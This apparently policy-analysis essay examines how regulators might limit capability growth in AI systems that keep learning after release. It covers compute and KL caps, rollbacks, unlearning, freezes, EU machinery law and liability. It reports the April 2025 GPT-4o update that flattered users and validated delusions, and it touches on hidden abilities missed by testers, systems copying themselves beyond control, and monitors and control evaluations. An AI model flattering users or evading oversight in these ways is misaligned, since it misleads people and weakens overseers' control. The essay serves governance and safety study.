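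Unlike the other caps, a KL cap comes with a mathematical guarantee. Pinsker's inequality implies that an update can't raise the success rate on a set of questions by more than √(KL/2), where KL is measured over whole answers and averaged over those questions. To guarantee a gain below 2 percentage points, the regulator would have to cap this average at 0.0008. An update that taught the assistant the dishwasher's name would exceed the cap if more than one question in about 8,500 asked for it. If one question in a hundred did, the average would be about 0.07, which would not rule out a gain of 18 points. A KL cap strict enough to rule out growth would therefore rule out most upkeep as well.

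Experiments support KL divergence as a measure of side effects. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained language models on new tasks such as mathematics and tool use, by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning, and measured how much of their earlier ability the models lost. The KL divergence between the trained and original models on the new task was the best predictor of this forgetting. In a small experiment with images, it accounted for 96% of the variation, while the distance the weights had moved predicted forgetting much less well.

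This finding is about the capabilities a model loses, not the gains that a ban on growth would restrict. Reinforcement learning reached the same skill on the new task as supervised fine-tuning with a smaller KL divergence, so operators under a KL cap would have a reason to switch to it. In Huan and colleagues' mathematics experiments, gains from reinforcement learning also spread further than those from supervised fine-tuning.

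### Large gains from very small updates

Small inputs can produce large gains, which makes caps on inputs less useful. The best-known evidence comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues, who in 2025 used reinforcement learning to train a mathematical language model with 1.5 billion parameters on a single problem. The model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on about 1,200 problems gave the same score.

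A cap on the number of training examples would have allowed this update, because it used only one example and no cap could be lower than that. A cap on the learning rate would hardly have helped, because the rate was only 0.000001. At that rate, no weight could have moved much more than 0.0015 over the 1,500 steps.

The run used more computation than "one example" suggests. Each step used 128 copies of the problem, and the model made eight attempts at each copy. If an attempt averages 1,000 tokens, 1,500 steps take very roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, including generating the attempts. That is about as much as the retailer's Sunday job uses, so any limit on computation that let the retailer teach its assistant the new price list would also allow a run like this one.

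But researchers disagree about how much of the gain was new ability. In a later version of their paper, Wang and colleagues attributed only 8.6 of the 37.6 points to something beyond correcting the format of the answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, also from 2025, Shao, Li and colleagues rewarded a larger model of the same family at random. Its score on the same test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when it was rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so they must have brought out behavior the model already had. They often failed to improve models from other families. Yue, Chen and colleagues found in the same year that base models, given enough attempts at each problem, solved at least as many problems as versions trained by reinforcement learning.

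Given these results, supporters of caps can reply with some force that small updates may release existing abilities but create few new ones. If capability means what a system can do at its best, most of the gain from the sail problem was better elicitation, and a thorough tester would have found the ability before approval. The reply is only partly convincing, because 8.6 points is still more than four times a 2-point margin, and because even leading laboratories have sometimes failed to find hidden abilities beforehand.

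In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues trained an adapter of 13 parameters, 26 bytes in all, for a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters. The model then solved 91% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. On harder tests, the method achieved about 90% of the usual improvement while training a thousandth as many parameters. It needed reinforcement learning, because supervised fine-tuning required updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance.

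The 26-byte adapter that improved the model's reasoning is too small to store much mathematics, so the knowledge must already have been in the model. The names of four hundred products take about 4,000 bytes as plain text. A cap on adapter size would therefore block the product list long before it blocked the reasoning adapter. This matters most for highly capable models, which may have more hidden ability that a small update could bring out.

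### One page and one gigabyte

The size of an addition to memory is also a poor measure of how much capability it adds. Suppose the retailer gives its assistant a gigabyte of old order records, which is roughly 330,000 pages at about 3,000 bytes a page. The assistant can now answer more questions about old orders, but it is no better at working out what went wrong with them. Then someone adds one page that explains how to find a double payment: match payments to orders, group them by customer and date, look for repeated amounts, and check for refunds before replying. With that page, the assistant can handle a kind of dispute it used to get wrong.

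A cap in bytes would give the records 330,000 times as much weight as the procedure. The regulator could instead let facts accumulate freely and require staff to approve each new procedure. The retailer could manage this, since its assistant probably needs a few dozen procedures at most.

The distinction fails when records contain worked examples. Records of three thousand old repairs are facts about the past, but a language model that reads five similar cases before it answers can imitate the reasoning in them. Limiting how much stored text the scaffold copies into the context window would reduce this effect, but it would also make the assistant worse at long disputes, and a page of good worked examples would still fit within the limit.

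Existing thresholds don't cover capability that an assistant gains from stored notes. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares several regimes and reports that all of them attach duties to the computation used in training and none to *inference*, the computation used when a model answers. Stored notes require almost no training computation, but they increase inference because the assistant reads more text before each reply.

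### How a fixed cap erodes

Even a well-chosen cap on computation becomes looser over time, because researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. Progress can also come suddenly. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute a 7.2-fold reduction, or around two years of average progress, to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

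The estimates vary widely. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gave an interval of about 1.8 to 5.3 for the yearly factor. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues argued that most of the gains appear only in very large models. They tested the main inventions of 2012 to 2023 at small scale, added estimates for others, and could account for a total factor of less than 100 over those eleven years, or at most about 1.5 a year. Aaron Scher, the first author of the MIRI draft, suggested in a quick analysis in December 2025 that the computation needed to catch up with an existing model might fall by a factor of 60 a year.

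The table shows how long it would take, at each rate, before an unmonitored run of 10²² FLOP could match what takes 10²⁴ today.

| Fall in computation needed each year | Years until 10²² FLOP does the work of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | 11 |
| Factor of 1.8 | 8 |
| Factor of 3 | 4 |
| Factor of 5.3 | 3 |
| Factor of 60 | 1 |

A treaty meant to last for decades would have to lower its limits many times at almost any of these rates. The MIRI draft allows for this by letting the head of the technical body make an immediate change to a limit, lasting 30 days, if waiting would be dangerous. But lower limits require inspectors to monitor smaller groups of chips. If the limit fell by a factor of three a year, the number of H100s allowed without monitoring would drop from 16 to less than one after three years, and eventually governments would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues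 consider that undesirable and perhaps impossible, which is one reason they also want to ban research into better training methods. The table assumes no such ban works.

These estimates mostly concern training a model from scratch. Nobody has a comparable figure for updates to finished models, but the 26-byte adapter suggests that progress there can be fast too.

### Cheap, hard to dispute, and easy to lower

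Supporters can accept much of this and still prefer caps, because the alternatives take a lot of work. Even on favourable assumptions, the retailer would need about 1,950 questions to show that a harmless adapter had stayed within a 2-point margin on one capability, while checking the adapter's computation takes a few minutes.

Caps are also harder to dispute than test scores, though not as hard as they seem. The European Commission accepts estimates of computation with a 30% margin of error. For models in the highest risk class, it counts the computation used to generate private training data, including answers the developer throws away. But it doesn't count the computation used to train a parent model for distillation. If a ban used the same method, the retailer could train its adapter to imitate a much stronger model and count only its own small share of the computation.

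*Beyond Training* summarises work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who list other ways to get a highly capable model while staying below a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or use more computation when the model answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing regimes have no independent technical check on reported computation, so an inspector may also be unable to confirm the figure.

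A regulator can lower the cap, but a lower cap tends to block routine upkeep before it blocks capability growth. A retailer's assistant has to store new information such as product names, while a skill that the model already partly has may need only a small update. If the limit were low enough, the retailer would have to stop training the assistant's adapter and keep everything in the assistant's notes, which the cap on computation doesn't cover.

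A cap is still a sensible defence against large jumps in capability. None of the small updates described here gave a model a new body of knowledge, and adding a whole field of expertise would probably take far more data and computation than the retailer uses on a Sunday. A regulator could set the cap somewhat above normal upkeep and require a full comparison with the frozen reference whenever an operator exceeds it. If the retailer stayed below the cap, it could skip the full comparison but would still have to run the short test on Monday morning.

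## Whether the change can be undone

Capability tests and caps are meant to establish how much a system has gained, or could gain, from an update. A regulator could leave that question open and instead adopt a reversibility rule, which allows a system to learn as long as its operator can restore an earlier state and remove the change.

The argument for such a rule is that a mistaken permission costs little if it doesn't last. As a rough formula,

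loss = h × (t(notice) + t(restore)) + L

where h is the harm that the changed system does per day, the two times are in days, and L is any harm that continues after the operator has restored the old version. Suppose an adapter teaches the retailer's assistant to grant €1,000 of unjustified refunds a day. If the retailer notices after three days and needs one more to restore the old adapter, it loses €4,000. If nobody notices until a half-yearly test, it may lose more than €180,000. Neither figure depends on how well the assistant can program or plan. If every change were quickly and completely reversible, the regulator could allow useful learning without first settling how capable the system had become, which has proved expensive to measure.

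### State, copies and effects

"Completely" is the difficult word, because there are three different things an operator might have to undo.

| What has to be undone | Examples from the retailer | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| The system's state | The adapter, the notes, the version of the main model | The retailer, if it kept copies |
| Copies and descendants | A stolen adapter; another model trained on the assistant's answers | Whoever holds each one |
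| Effects in the world | Refunds already paid; a customer's address sent to a stranger | Sometimes nobody |

The model's state is the easiest to restore, since removing the adapter leaves exactly the model the retailer licensed, though a rollback can still go wrong.

### Rolling back the assistant

Suppose a test in May shows that the assistant, which now writes its own database queries, has improved at programming by more than the margin, and the regulator orders the retailer to return to the February version. The retailer might need an hour to pause the Sunday job, replace the current adapter with the one from the end of February, and have the developer confirm that the main model hasn't changed since then.

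The notes are harder to deal with. The assistant has written several hundred since February, and most contain information the retailer wants to keep, such as common faults in this spring's dishwashers. So the retailer restores the adapter and leaves the notes alone. On Tuesday, a customer asks about a double payment. The scaffold searches the notes, finds a query that the May version wrote, and copies it into the context window. The restored assistant wouldn't have written that query by itself, but it can easily change the customer number and run it. The staff mark the conversation as good, and the adapter trains on it the next Sunday the job runs. Within weeks the skill is back in the weights, and the assistant is writing new notes about it.

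*Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this movement between weights and memory *backflow*. The paper deals with private medical data, but a skill can return by the same route. The reverse can also happen. If an operator clears only the memory, the model may reproduce the deleted content from its weights and save it again. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that stored content can also reinforce itself, because it influences what the system retrieves later.

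Wang and colleagues propose keeping a record of which notes derive from which. When an operator deletes a note, the software also deletes anything that depends on it alone. The operator retrains the weights only after this deletion, so that retraining can't restore the content from an uncleaned memory. Items with other sources can remain. That is sensible for shared medical knowledge, but a summary of fifty billing conversations might remain with a working query in it.

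The retailer would do better to restore the notes from the same date as the adapter and have its staff re-enter the new product facts from the catalogue. It must also empty the queue of conversations waiting for the next Sunday job, because the May version produced them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI carried out a much larger rollback when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they had weakened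 the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon complained in large numbers, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions reports that the model had supported delusions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back first, and paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

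Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt "slightly" off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because the other results were good. It has since promised to add a sycophancy test and to treat behavior problems as a reason to block a launch.

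The episode partly supports the case for reversibility, because OpenAI could restore the old model first and investigate the cause afterwards. But even with a huge number of people using the product, noticing the problem took about three days, longer than the restoration. A retailer with a few hundred conversations a day could take much longer to notice a change, particularly one its customers enjoyed.

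The rollback also covered only the model. If someone had quit a job that weekend with ChatGPT's encouragement, restoring the old version on Tuesday wouldn't have reversed that. OpenAI doesn't discuss what happened to memories that ChatGPT saved during those days, although it had found that user memory sometimes made the flattery worse.

### Copies and descendants

OpenAI could withdraw the update because people were using the model through its service. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said that nobody could have rolled back an open-source model. The developer of such a model can publish a corrected version, but people who have downloaded the old weights can keep using them. The retailer's adapter would be just as hard to recall if an employee posted it online, though anyone without access to the main model would have little use for it.

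A model's descendants are harder to trace than its copies, because a later model can inherit a behavior without sharing any files with the earlier one. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in which the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The company traced this largely to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had given higher rewards to answers that mentioned such creatures. That personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

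In March 2026, OpenAI retired the personality and removed the reward from training. Mentions of goblins became rarer in the model then in use, but more common again in the next model, GPT-5.5, which had never offered the Nerdy personality. GPT-5.5's training had started before anyone found the cause, and its training data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI thinks earlier models' answers had carried the habit into later training, and it had to add an instruction to its coding product to suppress the habit. If a rewarded skill spread in the same way, restoring the model that first learned it would not remove it from later models.

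### Removing knowledge without a stored copy

Restoring an old version also discards everything useful the system has learned since. An operator may want to remove one item and keep the rest, or may not have stored a copy of the old version. *Machine unlearning* is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on particular data.

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested how thoroughly five unlearning methods remove private information. They trained language models on invented records of 400 people until the models could reproduce them perfectly, then tried to remove a few of the records. After one method, a model answered questions about the postcodes in those records with nonsense. The researchers then made it pick the *least* likely letter or digit at each position, which recovered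 nearly 97% of the postcodes. The method had penalised the right answers, which pushed them to the bottom of the model's ranking but left them easy to find. The same procedure recovered nothing from a model trained without those records.

The postcode test covered only five people, so the exact figure shouldn't be given much weight, but other kinds of record gave similar results. Teaching the model to decline such questions raised its error score for years of birth to 0.82, where 1 is the worst, but the error fell to 0.03 when the researchers allowed only plausible years as answers. Another method, negative preference optimisation, resisted recovery better, although a wider search still found traces of the postcodes. All these recovery techniques need access to the model's internal probabilities, which a thief with the weights would have but a customer wouldn't.

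Further training can also bring knowledge back. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), Xu, Yue and colleagues removed scientific abstracts and computer code from a model that had predicted them with 78.9% accuracy. One method lowered the accuracy to between 66% and 71%, depending on its settings, and a single round of training on the removed material raised it to about 77%. Training on the removed material is the easiest way to restore it and would teach some of it to any model, but training on unrelated data also restored part of the lost accuracy, though more slowly. The retailer's assistant gets more training every Sunday, so ordinary upkeep could gradually undo the removal. Xu and colleagues very rarely found permanent removal that left other abilities intact.

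Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) report in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* that, even after unlearning appears to have worked, simple calculations can still extract data the model was meant to forget from its internal representations.

The evidence on systems with memory is less clear. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, gave a memory store to six models that had undergone unlearning, and five of them then scored higher on questions about the removed facts. They conclude that memory can restore forgotten answers. But they also say that the store held no record of the people concerned, and their score counts words shared with the correct answer, so the memory may only have helped the models phrase their answers in the expected way.

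An operator can remove the effects of unwanted training data exactly if it prepares in advance. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) recorded the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates during training, and kept a copy of the model from before it was trained on the unwanted data. Repeating the training from that copy with the unwanted examples blanked out produced a model of about 2.8 billion parameters that matched, bit for bit, the result of a separate run without those examples. This works only with the same hardware and software, and an operator that did not keep the records can't produce them later.

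How much training the operator has to repeat depends on where the unwanted examples fall. If k of them are scattered at random through a training run, the earliest comes on average 1/(k + 1) of the way through, so the operator has to repeat an average of k/(k + 1) of the run. That is half for a single example and 95% for nineteen. The retailer could do this easily, because repeating three months of its Sunday jobs, at about 90 minutes each, would take about 20 hours. The developer of a large model might have to repeat months of training.

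### A rollback drill

An operator that claims it can reverse its updates should have to demonstrate it, much as a company tests its backups by restoring them. The regulator could choose a past date without warning and have the retailer do the following on a spare copy of its system:

1. Restore the adapter, notes, instructions, tools and main model from that date, and record how long it takes.
2. Calculate a *hash* of every file, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the one recorded at the time.
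3. Rerun the approval tests and compare the answers with the stored results.
4. Let the restored system learn from several weeks of ordinary conversations, then test it again.

Matching hashes prove that the files are the same, but they don't cover a database connection that someone has since widened. Tests may reveal that difference, but they can miss something that the model still contains, so the retailer needs both checks. The tests should compare the restored system with the original for equivalence, since it should be neither better nor worse. With a margin of 2 points either way and results that differ on 10% of questions, this takes about 2,600 questions, compared with 1,950 for ruling out a gain alone.

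The last step, a check for backflow, also needs a comparison. The assistant learned to write queries from ordinary work, so it might relearn the skill the same way even after a perfect rollback. The retailer should therefore give the same conversations to the restored system and to a copy of the frozen reference that has never held the later notes or adapters. If the restored system regains the skill much faster than the copy learns it, the rollback was probably incomplete.

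A drill of this kind tests only the system's state. It can't recall a leaked adapter or recover a refund.

### Growth that comes off and facts that stay

Reversibility does not separate capability growth from upkeep. Deleting the 26-byte adapter that greatly improved a model's mathematics restores the original model exactly. A customer's postcode may be impossible to remove with confidence if an operator has trained it into the main weights and kept no earlier copy of them. A rule based on reversibility alone would therefore allow the adapter and forbid the postcode, although a ban on capability growth is meant to do the reverse.

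The retailer can detach the adapter in a second and reattach it just as quickly. After a rollback, the more capable version may still be in the archive, where an employee or a thief could find it. To make the reversal last, the retailer would have to delete that file and the conversations that could be used to recreate it. But the regulator may want the file kept as evidence, in which case somebody other than the retailer should hold it.

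People who fear a loss of human control have a stronger objection. They expect h to be enormous on the first day, or L to be enormous because the system has already copied itself elsewhere. A rollback within 24 hours is a good remedy for flattery and bad refunds, but it works only if people still control the system when they decide to roll it back.

Supporters can reply that reversibility is meant to complement other tests by limiting the harm from mistakes they miss, and that a rollback can contain most customer service mistakes. If the system failed its comparison with the frozen reference, the retailer could also return to the last version that passed. Pacchiardi and colleagues would let monitors trigger such a rollback automatically. The retailer could reduce irreversible harm by waiting a day before paying large refunds and by keeping customers' personal details out of the adapter's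 training data.

Reversibility is useful as a condition alongside another test, but the regulator should set the deadline for a rollback in advance. OpenAI returned to a version it had replaced only days earlier. After a year, the retailer may have let go of the staff who used to settle billing disputes, which would give it a strong reason to argue for keeping the new version.

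## The view that no test of results will do

Capability tests and rollbacks both come after the learning. Some people think that is too late, or that no test will ever be good enough. They favor barring deployed systems from learning unless a person approves each change, setting rules for how the learning may work, or holding someone responsible for whatever the system becomes.

### The case for freezing

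The simplest rule is to keep a released system exactly as it is until someone approves a change. The best argument for it comes from control theory, the engineering of machines that regulate themselves. An *open-loop* system runs the same way whatever its results, like a lawn sprinkler on a timer that runs even in the rain, while a *closed-loop* system adjusts to its results, like a sprinkler with a moisture sensor. In this argument, closed-loop AI is AI that changes its own behavior in response to its results without a person's judgement in between.

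An open-loop system may be excellent at its task, but it can't improve itself. A person has to notice that it could improve and decide whether it should. Supporters of this view point to nuclear weapons, where a device that retaliates automatically is more dangerous than one that waits for a human decision. They would start with a moratorium on autonomous systems that improve themselves or train other AIs. One of them guesses that this would make humanity perhaps 20% safer.

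Unlike a comparison with a frozen reference, a freeze doesn't depend on anyone guessing which abilities to test. It also leaves one version to examine instead of thousands.

One objection to a freeze on closed loops is that they are already common. Since the mid-1990s, factories have used controllers with neural networks that estimate the state of a chemical process and predict how it will respond to an adjustment. Self-driving cars and some heating systems also use feedback. But much of this feedback only changes what a machine does next. A thermostat doesn't get better at heating when it turns the heating off, so a freeze could exempt it by covering only lasting changes.

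Staff at the retailer mark the good conversations before the Sunday job trains on them. The retailer might call this human oversight, but staff don't judge the assistant that the training produces. Under a freeze, someone would decide on Monday whether to install the new adapter. She could read the week's conversations, but would learn little from them about what the adapter had learned, or she could compare it with the frozen reference, which is a test of results. Approval therefore still needs evidence, but under a freeze the old version stays in place if the evidence is poor or the responsible person is away.

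People can want human judgement in the loop without wanting a freeze. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, call self-improvement "fraught with danger", but they propose building AI systems that do AI research together with people, from the first ideas to the experiments. They expect this to make research both faster and safer.

### Too costly or too weak

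*A Narrow Path* contains a rule of this kind, a condition that no AIs improve other AIs. It would forbid AI from playing a "major role" in research or development that improves AI. The aim is to keep such improvement slow enough for people to supervise, and to stop anyone from using AI to break through limits on AI development. A programmer could still let an AI assistant correct typos or write trivial functions, but a language model could not train itself by optimising its own parameters.

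In October 2024, a critic of the plan argued that any line between major and minor roles would be either far too restrictive to implement or far too weak to be useful. A function that searches for the best training settings is a few lines long, so a programmer might call it trivial, yet its purpose is to improve a model. Many programmers also have an AI draft code that they then edit. They could have written the code themselves more slowly, and it's unclear how much time the AI must save before its role becomes major. Laboratories would push for the loosest answer, since the rule interferes with their main work.

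The critic also doubted that the rule added much to the plan's other conditions. People disagree about how likely AI is to improve out of control by accident, and other measures would work better against malicious developers. A less burdensome plan could rely on control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would hold even if an AI system worked against them.

The plan's reply to this criticism was that limiting the rule to "found systems" exempts all but a very small part of AI activity. There is a good reason to single out systems produced by optimisation, since an inspector can read a change to handwritten software line by line but can't read a new skill off a list of changed weights. But the reply doesn't address the criticism, because it specifies which software the rule covers, while the critic had asked how large a role AI may play in improving that software. The exemption would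 also apply to the retailer's order database but not to its assistant.

### "Self-evolving behaviour" in European law

European Union law already singles out some machines because they learn. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which sets safety rules for machinery, applies from 20 January 2027. According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess six kinds of product. Four are mechanical, and include the lifts that garages use to raise cars but not chainsaws. The other two are safety components and built-in safety systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". An example might be a camera system that stops a warehouse robot when somebody steps in front of it.

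The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery*, as adopted in 2023, gives the reasons. The old list of risky products was based on a product's use or its protective function. The new list includes self-evolving safety systems because they depend on data, are opaque and autonomous, and are connected to other systems, which might make harm more likely and more severe. The extra scrutiny is therefore based on how a system works and applies before anyone has measured what it learned.

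The regulation doesn't forbid learning. It forbids a machine to change its own settings or rules, even during a "learning phase", if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. A self-evolving machine must keep to its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The manufacturer's risk assessment has to cover the evolution it intends. These rules suit a robot arm fairly well, because engineers can list most of the ways an arm might hurt someone. A similar list for an assistant that can write any text would be much longer. (The assistant has no moving parts, so the regulation doesn't apply to it.)

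The regulation never defines "self-evolving behaviour". Suppose the manufacturer trains the warehouse camera's neural network in its laboratory and fixes the weights before selling it. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that such a system is still covered, and so is one that a developer trained by reinforcement learning and then froze. In its view, the unpredictability comes from the fact that the system learned its behavior at all. On the narrower reading, only a system that continues to learn in use is self-evolving. The text gives each side something:

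| Passage in the regulation | For the narrow reading | For the broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" | A network with fixed weights no longer evolves | Its behavior evolved during training, without a programmer writing it |
| Reasons for scrutiny, such as data dependency and opacity | Learning in use makes both worse | A fixed network has both problems too |
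| Exemption for software "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only for certain automated functions | A fixed network can't learn | Nobody programmed its behavior, so it fails the second condition |
| Risks from an intended evolution during the product's lifecycle | This describes change after sale | This is only one of the risks to assess |

The narrow reading fits the word "self-evolving" better, but the broad reading better fits the reasons for the rule. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021), which accompanied the original proposal, mentions a concern that software updates change a machine's behavior after sale, and another that manufacturers may be unable to assess machine learning fully before sale. It doesn't settle which reading is correct.

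Official guidance hasn't settled the question either. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a news page from a seller of product-safety software, reports that four draft chapters of the official guide were available by November 2026. The chapter on control systems covers attacks and software logs, but not the provisions on learning. The official guide's editors had not yet fully agreed on the draft about AI safety functions, and the guide won't be legally binding. Intertek sells AI assurance and compliance services, so it would benefit from the broad reading.

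A ban on capability growth would face the same choice of wording. On the narrow reading, a manufacturer can avoid the compulsory outside assessment by switching off learning before sale, so it has a strong reason to do so. On the broad reading, a frozen network and one that learns every night go through the same procedure, so freezing the product doesn't avoid the assessment.

### Prescribing how a system may learn

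Control engineers usually allow adaptation within limits. In factories, they restrict how fast, how far and in which direction a controller may change a setting. A regulator could similarly approve a learning method once and then allow any update the method produces.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe several designs that might make learning predictable enough to approve in this way. One is a *contractive* update rule, which pulls different states of a system together. If F stands for a week of learning, and z and z′ are the states of two copies that have the same experiences that week, the rule is contractive when

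‖F(z) − F(z′)‖ ≤ k × ‖z − z′‖, with k less than 1

The double bars denote distance. With k = 0.8, a year of weekly updates shrinks any difference between the copies to less than a hundred-thousandth of its original size, so small initial differences soon stop mattering.

The retailer could come close to this by pulling the adapter a fifth of the way back towards its approved version every Sunday before adding the new week's change:

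w(t+1) = w(0) + 0.8 × (w(t) − w(0)) + u(t)

Here w(0) is the approved adapter, w(t) is the adapter after t weeks, and u(t) is the week's change. If no weekly change is larger than U, the adapter can never get further than U / (1 − 0.8) = 5U from the approved version, however long it keeps learning. Two copies will converge only if the week's change also depends very little on the adapter's current state, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

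The drawback is that the assistant forgets what it learns. After ten weeks, only about a tenth of the original change remains, so the retailer would have to keep teaching it the same product names or store them elsewhere. Limiting distance also does not limit capability, as the 26-byte adapter showed.

Designers also have a choice to make when a system picks its own experiences. A system that rewards itself for finding something new will get into situations that testers might never have reached, but its path will be more sensitive to small differences. One built to avoid surprise will be more stable, but may settle into a habit that is hard to break. The choice matters little for the retailer's assistant, which can't choose its customers, but a good deal for an agent that decides which tools to use or what to look up next.

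*Gated adaptation* stops a system from accumulating experience beyond the period for which forecasts are reliable. If testers could forecast the assistant's behavior eight weeks ahead but not twelve, it would stop accumulating experience after eight weeks, and the retailer could let it resume after a new evaluation. A *circuit-breaker* pauses or reverses learning when a monitor can no longer predict the system, or when the system approaches behavior that nobody has explored.

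Both depend on the monitor. Evaluators would train it on the simulated histories they run before release, which could use scripted tasks, simulated users or tasks that the system chooses itself. At regular intervals they would switch off the learning and test each copy. Each test gives the monitor an example that combines the system's earlier state, what it experienced afterwards, and how it then behaved. The monitor learns to forecast behavior from many such examples. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite early work by Bigelow and others, who used a statistical model to predict how a language model's behavior changes as evidence accumulates within one conversation.

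But predictable learning can still add capability. If a system got one point better at breaking into computers every week, exactly as forecast, a circuit-breaker that reacted only to surprises would never trip. It might, however, stop the learning at once over a large but harmless surprise, such as a sudden improvement in the system's Portuguese. The regulator would therefore also have to say which forecasts are unacceptable, which requires a list of capabilities with a margin for each, as a frozen reference does.

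Pacchiardi and colleagues would probably agree, since they propose these designs to make evaluation possible, not to replace it. They also concede that using the designs is voluntary. Market pressure and concern for reputation may persuade some developers, but not all, and Pacchiardi and colleagues leave how to make the designs compulsory to later work. It is also uncertain whether a general-purpose system can learn predictably at all, and they think only experiments can show this.

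### Who answers for a changed copy

A legislator could assign liability for harm instead of regulating either the learning or its results. Nobody would have to define capability growth. The liable company would have its own reasons to test, limit learning or switch it off, and it could choose the cheapest way.

Choosing the company is difficult, and Wilf-Townsend doesn't settle the question in the example of the insurance tool that learns to discriminate. The agent caused the change but didn't intend it, and was the least able to foresee it. The software company that adapted the tool knew the industry and its legal risks. The developer of the underlying model understood the technology best, but had taken effective precautions against racial discrimination.

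He finds it easier to blame a user who deliberately modifies a model to do something illegal. Even then, it is unclear how much responsibility the developer should bear for selling a tool that people could modify like this. The user may also be hard to find or unable to pay. If a changed copy could do €500 million of damage and its owner has €5 million, the owner would bear at most 1% of the loss and so has little reason to be careful.

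The Machinery Regulation is more definite, making the manufacturer responsible for the evolution it intended. Anyone in the supply chain who modifies a machine in a way that might affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's duties, and a substantial modification that the manufacturer didn't plan requires a new assessment. For the insurance tool, the useful question would then be whether the seller had planned for it to learn from its users. If so, the seller should have considered what they might teach it. If the seller hadn't planned for this, the agent would have to count as a modifier merely for using the product. That seems harsh, because the European Union has manufacturers do the assessment on the grounds that they know the design in detail, and an insurance agent lacks that knowledge.

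This is a reason to put most of the duty on whoever enabled the learning. Wilf-Townsend mentions that regulators may want to do this by regulating how developers let their models change. They could also examine individual copies, but continuously monitoring each user's copy would raise serious privacy concerns. He also notes that the choice may depend on where the copies run, since a developer has far more control over copies it hosts than over those on customers' own computers.

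Liability works best for harms like discrimination, where a victim can sue and a company can pay. It offers little to people who fear losing control of AI altogether because, like a rollback, it comes after the harm.

### What a frozen system loses

The drawbacks of a freeze grow with time. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many systems should never stop learning after release. They discuss reinforcement learning in what they call *measurable deployment*, where a system can't learn everything it needs beforehand but receives a reliable signal of how well it is doing. For example, a ride-hailing company can count completed rides, and a coding assistant can record which of its suggestions programmers accept.

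They give four reasons why such a system's world changes. The retailer's assistant would meet all of them:

- *Its own actions change what comes next.* Once it has taught enough customers to clean the filter, the complaints that still arrive are about other faults.
- *The surroundings change by themselves.* Dishwashers age, and more people write after Christmas.
- *The goals change.* The retailer decides that keeping a customer matters more than avoiding a refund.
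- *Something new happens.* A faulty batch of pumps fails in a way that no earlier conversation describes.

In a small experiment, Behdin and colleagues simulated a pendulum whose joint slowly rusted. A controller with a fixed policy eventually failed as the friction grew, while one that continued learning kept working.

Their commercial examples are more impressive but harder to interpret. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles more than 400 million requests a day. At the time they describe, its developers could collect reactions and update the model in one and a half to two hours. It showed 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system that continuously learned how to match drivers with passengers. Lyft reported millions of additional rides a year and more than $30 million in extra annual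 revenue. Both results show that learning from real use can improve a product, but not how much of the gain would have remained if the companies had then frozen the systems and retrained them every month.

That comparison matters because few supporters of a freeze want one that lasts for ever. They want a person to approve each change. Performance would then follow a sawtooth, falling as the world changes and recovering with each approved update. If it falls by r points a week and an update every n weeks restores it fully, the average loss is

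r × n / 2

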